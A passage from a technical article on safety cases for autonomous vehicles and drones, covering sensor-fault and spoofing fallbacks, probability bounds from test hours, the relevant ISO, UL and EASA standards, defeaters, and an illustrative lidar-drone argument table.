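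*Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, recommends that such systems monitor the age of the sensor data, the uncertainty of the state estimate, the size of the residuals and whether the filter still has a solution. The system has to switch to the fallback while it can still recover, allowing for sensing and switching delays. For the vehicle that lost its radar, that means within 0.66 seconds. The survey also calls for rules about when normal control may resume, because an attack that starts and stops could otherwise make the system switch back and forth.

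### Attacks that trigger the fallback

An attacker can use any automatic fallback to halt the machine. Someone who wants to stop a delivery robot does not need to stay below the alarm threshold, because triggering the alarm stops the robot. For example, the lidar attack on a ground vehicle made it stop by cutting off its data. A more sensitive detector limits the damage from undetected attacks but makes these stops easier to cause.

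False alarms have the same effect without an attacker. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and a vehicle makes ten checks per second, it stops needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles in constant use would make 36 needless stops an hour. An attacker who can trigger the alarm in many vehicles at once, for example by jamming satellite signals over part of a city, may stop them all in the same streets.

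A graded response reduces this problem. After a single suspicious reading, the vehicle can slow down and rely more on its other sensors. It needs to stop only if the remaining sensors cannot support safe driving even at the lower speed. A slower vehicle needs less distance to stop, so the same sensor error leaves it more room to avoid a collision. Slowing down is less useful for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot fly below its stall speed.

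### Failures that sensor checks miss

These detectors all look for signs that the sensor data are wrong, but a safety filter can also fail when the data are correct. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that safety filters on humanoid robots can fail to prevent collisions even without an attack on the sensors, because their parameters are unsuitable or no safe input exists.

The braking vehicle can fail in the same way on a wet road. If its brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 5 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s is 67 m rather than 40 m. A filter with a very large λ starts braking only when the gap is 40 m, and the vehicle then hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The residuals look normal until the vehicle brakes, because the radar and the speed sensor are both accurate. The fault first shows when the speed falls more slowly than predicted, and by then the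 vehicle can no longer stop in time.

Testing the brakes earlier in the journey could reveal the problem while there is still room to slow down. If the filter has no solution, full braking is the obvious choice for this vehicle, because it reduces the impact speed even when it cannot prevent the collision. A humanoid reaching between a person and a table may have no obvious choice, because moving its arm away from one can bring it closer to the other.

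## What a safety assurance argument must establish

A vehicle with accurate sensors can still hit an obstacle on a wet road if nobody checked how well its brakes work in the rain. Engineers record such checks in an assurance argument, also called a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A barrier theorem can be part of that evidence, but engineers still have to check its assumptions.

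### Nine claims besides the theorem

For a controller that combines a safety filter with learned perception, at least nine other claims have to be true.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The safe set excludes the real hazards | Hazard analysis, accident records, review by people who operate similar machines | A collision while h is above zero |
| The dynamics and actuator limits are right | Brake tests with worn parts, a full load and wet roads | A stop that takes longer than the model allows |
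| The fault model covers the credible faults and attacks | Maintenance records, threat analysis, attacks on the actual hardware | An attack outside the model that works on this hardware |
| The perception error bound holds across the operating domain | Errors against a trusted reference, reported separately for each condition | A condition in which errors exceed the bound too often |
| Redundant sensors are independent enough | Analysis of shared power, timing, mounting and software | One event that disables more sensors than the model allows |
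| The filter always finds an input | A proof that includes the real input limits, or a systematic search for states without a solution | A reachable state without a solution, or a solver that misses its deadline |
| The controller detects violated assumptions in time and reaches a safe fallback | Deliberately injected faults, measured delays, fallback tests in bad conditions | A fallback that needs the failed sensor |
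| The code and parameters match the proof | Code review, tests on the final hardware, control over every change | A unit, parameter or update rate that differs from the proof |
| Engineers reopen the argument when new attacks appear | A named person who follows research and incidents and can restrict operation | A relevant attack that nobody assessed |

Simulations are weak evidence that the safe set is right, because engineers usually score them with the same function h that the filter uses. A run in which h stays positive then counts as safe even if the vehicle brakes so sharply that a car behind hits it.

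The claim about actuators must hold in the worst conditions of the operating domain. If the brakes decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s² on a level road, a 5 percent downhill slope reduces this to about 4.5 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 to 44 m. Engineers can add the slope to the model or exclude steep roads from the operating domain.

Mismatches between code and proof are easy to overlook. The basic CBF theorem assumes continuous time, but if the controller updates ten times per second, a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 2 m between updates. With a very large λ, the vehicle may start braking 38 m from the obstacle instead of 40 m and hit it at 4.5 m/s. An extra 2 m of margin or a proof for discrete steps solves this.

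The claims also affect each other. If engineers have to double the perception allowance because of new test data, fewer inputs satisfy the filter's condition, so they have to check again that the filter always finds one.

### The chance that the model does not hold

Let H be the event that the machine causes harm in a given hour, and M the event that the model holds throughout that hour, meaning that every assumption of the theorem is true. Harm happens either while the model holds or while it doesn't, so

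P(H) = P(H and M) + P(H and not M) ≤ P(H and M) + P(not M)

Suppose a theorem puts the chance of harm at 10⁻⁶ per hour while its model holds, and the chance that the model does not hold is 10⁻⁴ per hour. The total chance of harm is then at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive an hour a day could cause harm about ten times a day, compared with once every ten days if only the theorem's figure is counted.

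Lowering the first number from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ with a better proof reduces the total by about 1 percent. Lowering the second number from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ with better sensors or a wider fault model reduces it by 89 percent.

The inequality gives an upper limit because it counts every violated assumption as harm. Engineers can lower this limit by showing that detection and fallback prevent harm in, say, 99 of 100 violations, which reduces the second term to 10⁻⁶ and the total to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The fallback's success rate is then as important as the theorem and needs its own evidence.

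M requires several assumptions to hold at the same time, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. If there are eight assumptions, each with a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in a given hour, P(not M) for that hour is at most 8 × 10⁻⁵. This bound holds even if the failures are dependent, so the engineers do not have to prove independence at this step.

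Some assumptions are either true or false for the whole life of the design. Suppose reviewers believe there is a 1 percent chance that a programming error invalidates the proof. Either every vehicle with that software has the error or none does. Adding the 1 percent to the hourly figures would raise the limit to about 1 percent, which would make the other figures irrelevant and wrongly imply that the error appears in one hour out of every hundred. It is clearer to say that the limit is about 10⁻⁴ per hour if the code is correct, and that there is a 1 percent chance it isn't.

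### What test hours can support

Suppose engineers test a vehicle for n hours and see no violation of the model. If the true chance of a violation is p per hour and the hours are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The values of p that this record rules out at 95 percent confidence are those that would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

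p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A record of 30,000 hours without a violation therefore supports a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes three million hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would log 30,000 hours in 12.5 days and three million in almost three and a half years. A single violation raises the factor from 3 to about 4.7, so the engineers would need around 47,000 hours instead of 30,000 to support the 10⁻⁴ rate.

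These hours count only if the test could have detected a violation. A vehicle without a trusted reference for the gap can drive for 30,000 hours without anyone noticing that its error exceeded 2 m. The test conditions also have to resemble those of later use. After a software update, engineers need a reason to believe that the old hours still apply to the new version.

The same rule applies to trials of a fallback. If the fallback works in all 300 trials with injected faults, the result supports a failure chance of at most 1 percent, which just meets the 99 in 100 figure used above.

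None of this works for an attacker who adapts. The formula assumes that every hour carries the same risk, but the risk of an attack may be zero until somebody builds the equipment, and then close to 100 percent at a place and time the attacker chooses. A million hours of ordinary driving with a VLP-16 lidar would probably have included no spoofing, so the rule would have given a rate below three per million hours, even though the sensor accepts thousands of false points when spoofed.

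Hiring people to attack the machine gives better evidence, because every trial includes an attempt. If 300 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1 percent for a team with that equipment and knowledge. A real attacker may have better equipment and can keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The probability inequality is therefore most useful for accidental faults. For attacks, the argument should include what an attacker would need to break each assumption and what the machine does if that happens.

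### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, covers faults that make a car deviate from its intended function, and assumes that the function itself is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. If a camera fails to detect a stopped car in glare, the camera's limitation is, in the standard's terms, a functional insufficiency, and the glare is a triggering condition.

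Under ISO 21448, manufacturers identify such combinations, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and evaluate both known and unknown scenarios. They also monitor vehicles in use. The standard's example of a validation target is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour, and the 3/n rule gives the rate of hazardous behaviour that a given Y supports. These activities provide much of the evidence for the claims about the safe set and the perception error bound.

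ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. It states that no detailed list of requirements could suit every use of AI in cars, so it focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It covers data, verification, quantitative targets and periodic re-evaluation of the argument during operation. It leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. ISO lists both this document and ISO 21448 as due for revision, though both are still in their first editions.

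The third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to the whole vehicle and assumes that no human supervises it. It lists topics that a safety case should address, and UL Standards & Engagement expects design teams to add their own. The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a team that addresses every listed topic may still miss a hazard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for the higher levels of automation and recommends using UL 4600 and ISO 5083 alongside them.

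The most detailed public method for assuring the learned component comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) applies the method to an object detector for automated driving. AMLAS can support the claim about perception errors, but it takes the component's requirements from the wider system. If those requirements leave out an attack, even a well-made argument for the component will not cover it.

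Aviation has no final rules for machine learning yet. EASA (2026) wants evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests, representative data and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It suggests that authorities also ask how operators will detect data drift, falling performance and cyber threats after deployment. The third issue of EASA's guidance, released for consultation in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. The industry standard on machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is also a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

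According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's approach depends on separate definitions of the operation, the system's operational domain and the learned component's design domain. The separation matters if, for example, an aircraft is allowed to taxi at night but engineers calibrated its camera network only in daylight.

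### A worked example for stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives requirements for a camera system that detects traffic signs. It starts with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this number and the vehicle's stopping ability, it derives the requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 m. Other requirements limit false detections and the error in the sign's position, which can be at most 1.2 m.

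To estimate how many signs the vehicle will miss from the share of frames the network misses, the argument needs evidence about how the misses cluster. Suppose the network detects stop signs in 95 percent of frames. If misses were independent, it would almost never miss the same sign ten frames in a row. But if it never recognised one sign in 20, perhaps because of dirt, and always recognised the others, it would have the same detection rate and the vehicle would drive past one stop sign in 20.

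Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This score mixes missed signs, false detections and errors in position, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies all three requirements. Also testing each requirement separately would make that easier to check.

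The training data in the example consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, although the vehicle is meant for the UK. The engineers remove images of signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add British signs that are missing from German roads, and another requirement calls for equal numbers of every British sign. The camera that took the images also differs from the one on the vehicle. The stated justification is that the two cameras have identical resolution and comparable performance. An argument for a real vehicle would need measurements showing that their performance is comparable.

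People who did not develop the network assembled the verification data, including extra images of difficult conditions such as fog in low light. The selected network meets the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. To use this result, engineers have to show that the thickest fog in the operating domain corresponds to a haze level of at most 0.5. If they can't, the vehicle needs a way to recognise thicker fog and stop relying on the camera.

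The tests also include signs that are damaged or up to half covered, so they provide some evidence about randomly placed stickers, but much less about stickers designed to fool the network.

### Where safety and security analysis meet

Glare from a low sun and light from an attacker's lamp can blind a camera in the same way, but different standards cover them. ISO 21448 covers sun glare but excludes cybersecurity threats, and it refers attacks on a vehicle's vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Its definition of misuse also excludes any use of the system with the intention to cause harm.

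ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) covers a vehicle's cybersecurity risks from concept to decommissioning. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers rate how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. UL 4600 requires a security plan and otherwise leaves the details of information security to other standards, but it includes physical attacks. Its example is damage to a sensor, which covers a scratched lens more clearly than a laser attack that leaves the lidar intact.

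The safety and security teams both have to contribute to the fault model, although it is reasonable to divide their other work, since finding software vulnerabilities and measuring braking distances take different skills. The security team has to specify which false readings an attacker could produce, for how long and on how many sensors at once. The safety team then has to explain which of these would cause harm. A security engineer might consider a 10 m error in one distance reading minor without knowing that it can lead to a collision at 32 km/h.

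The exchange is harder when suppliers are involved, because a lidar manufacturer may know how many false points its sensor accepts but not that a customer's proof depends on them all lying within 8 degrees. Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), a set of slides on the planned revision, lists guidance for threat analysis from a supplier's viewpoint and for work with only partial information. Work on the new edition was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so the 2021 edition will probably remain current until 2029 or later.

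Security measures can create new hazards. Suppose a lidar runs only software with a valid signature. If the signature check fails before take-off, the drone stays on the ground, but if the lidar restarts in flight and the check fails then, the drone loses a sensor. The safety analysis has to treat a failed check as a fault and include it in the tests of the fallback.

### Defeaters and confirmation bias

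A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an argument. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute describe a method in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers find and eliminate the reasons it might be false.

The claim that lidar spoofing stays within 8 degrees illustrates the three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a measurement of 80 degrees on the same lidar. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that the test computer failed to record some of the false points. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the 2019 experiment measured what one team's equipment could do, which is weak evidence of what better equipment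 could do to the same lidar.

Anyone could have raised the undercutting doubt in 2019, before the rebutting measurement appeared in 2023. A designer who had written that doubt down would have known to test stronger equipment or to choose a method that tolerates a wider angle.

An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a similar device, the assurance claim point, which marks a place where engineers must justify an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby consider such work finished only when its authors are confident that no remaining doubt would change the conclusion.

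Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports this objection. Fuel caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. A safety case for the aircraft had recently been completed, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

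Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was badly made, that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge, and that confirmation bias can also affect a team filling in a checklist. These replies are fair, but a method that works only when people resist a common bias needs some protection against it. Recording defeaters gives partial protection, because the team that wants approval still chooses which doubts to record and decides when it has answered them. A long list of easily answered doubts can therefore make a weak argument look strong.

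Independent critics help more, particularly if their job is to break the argument and they have access to the hardware. In STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, engineers model how the system is controlled and then work out how each control action could be unsafe. The results can supply defeaters for a safety case, and an annex of ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of STPA. Little direct evidence shows that any of these practices reduces accidents, partly because serious accidents are too rare for methods to be compared.

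### An argument fragment for a lidar-guided drone

The delivery drone described earlier chooses between two navigation systems by matching its lidar scan with a map. The fragment below is about a repaired version that discards much wider sectors and checks for missing points. The numbers are illustrative.

**Top claim:** False or missing lidar points do not cause the drone to hit a mapped building.

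The safety argument applies to daytime flights at up to 5 m/s on surveyed streets, with one lidar model, one software version and a map less than 30 days old. It applies only when at most one of the two navigation systems is faulty.

If claims A to D hold, the controller finds and removes the false points, then selects the accurate navigation system. If it can't find a good match, claim E applies.

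| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. An attack affects at most 120 degrees of the scan, in one continuous sector | Laboratory attacks on this lidar model | Two lasers in different places could affect two separate sectors | Open |
| B. Without any 130-degree sector, the other points still determine the position to within 1 m | Simulated removal of every such sector at every metre of each route | Open squares have too few features | Answered: no flights over open squares |
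| C. The controller detects missing points | Removal tests in flight | Glass buildings also return few points | Answered: the map marks glass surfaces |
| D. Nobody has altered the lidar's software | Signed software, checked at every start | An attacker could add code before the manufacturer signs it | Open |
| E. Without a good match, the drone stops within 5 m and lands safely | 300 test flights with injected faults and no failures | The tests support only a 1 percent failure rate, and an attacker could choose a windy day | Partly answered: no flights above the tested wind speed |

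Claim B uses 130 degrees because the overlapping sectors start every 10 degrees, so at least one of them always contains the whole 120-degree patch.

The two open defeaters mean that the evidence does not yet support the top claim. The designer could test the drone against two lasers and redesign the matching if the drone fails. An easier option is to narrow the claim to attacks by a single laser on a lidar with genuine software. The operator would then have to decide whether the narrower claim is enough for flights over a busy street, and might not realise this from reading the theorem alone.

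The top claim also covers only mapped buildings. Obstacles missing from the map, such as a new construction crane, need a separate claim, with evidence that the drone can detect and avoid them.

The table makes it easier to decide how to respond to a newly published attack. If someone shows that a single laser can affect 150 degrees of this lidar's scan, claim A is false, and the simulations behind claim B, which removed only 130 degrees, no longer cover the attack. The engineers have to repeat them with sectors of at least 160 degrees, and some routes that passed before may now fail. According to BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2021) page, one aim of ISO/SAE 21434 is to keep up with evolving attack methods, but new simulations and flight tests can take months. The operator should decide in advance which routes the drones may still fly in the meantime and who has the authority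 to ground them.
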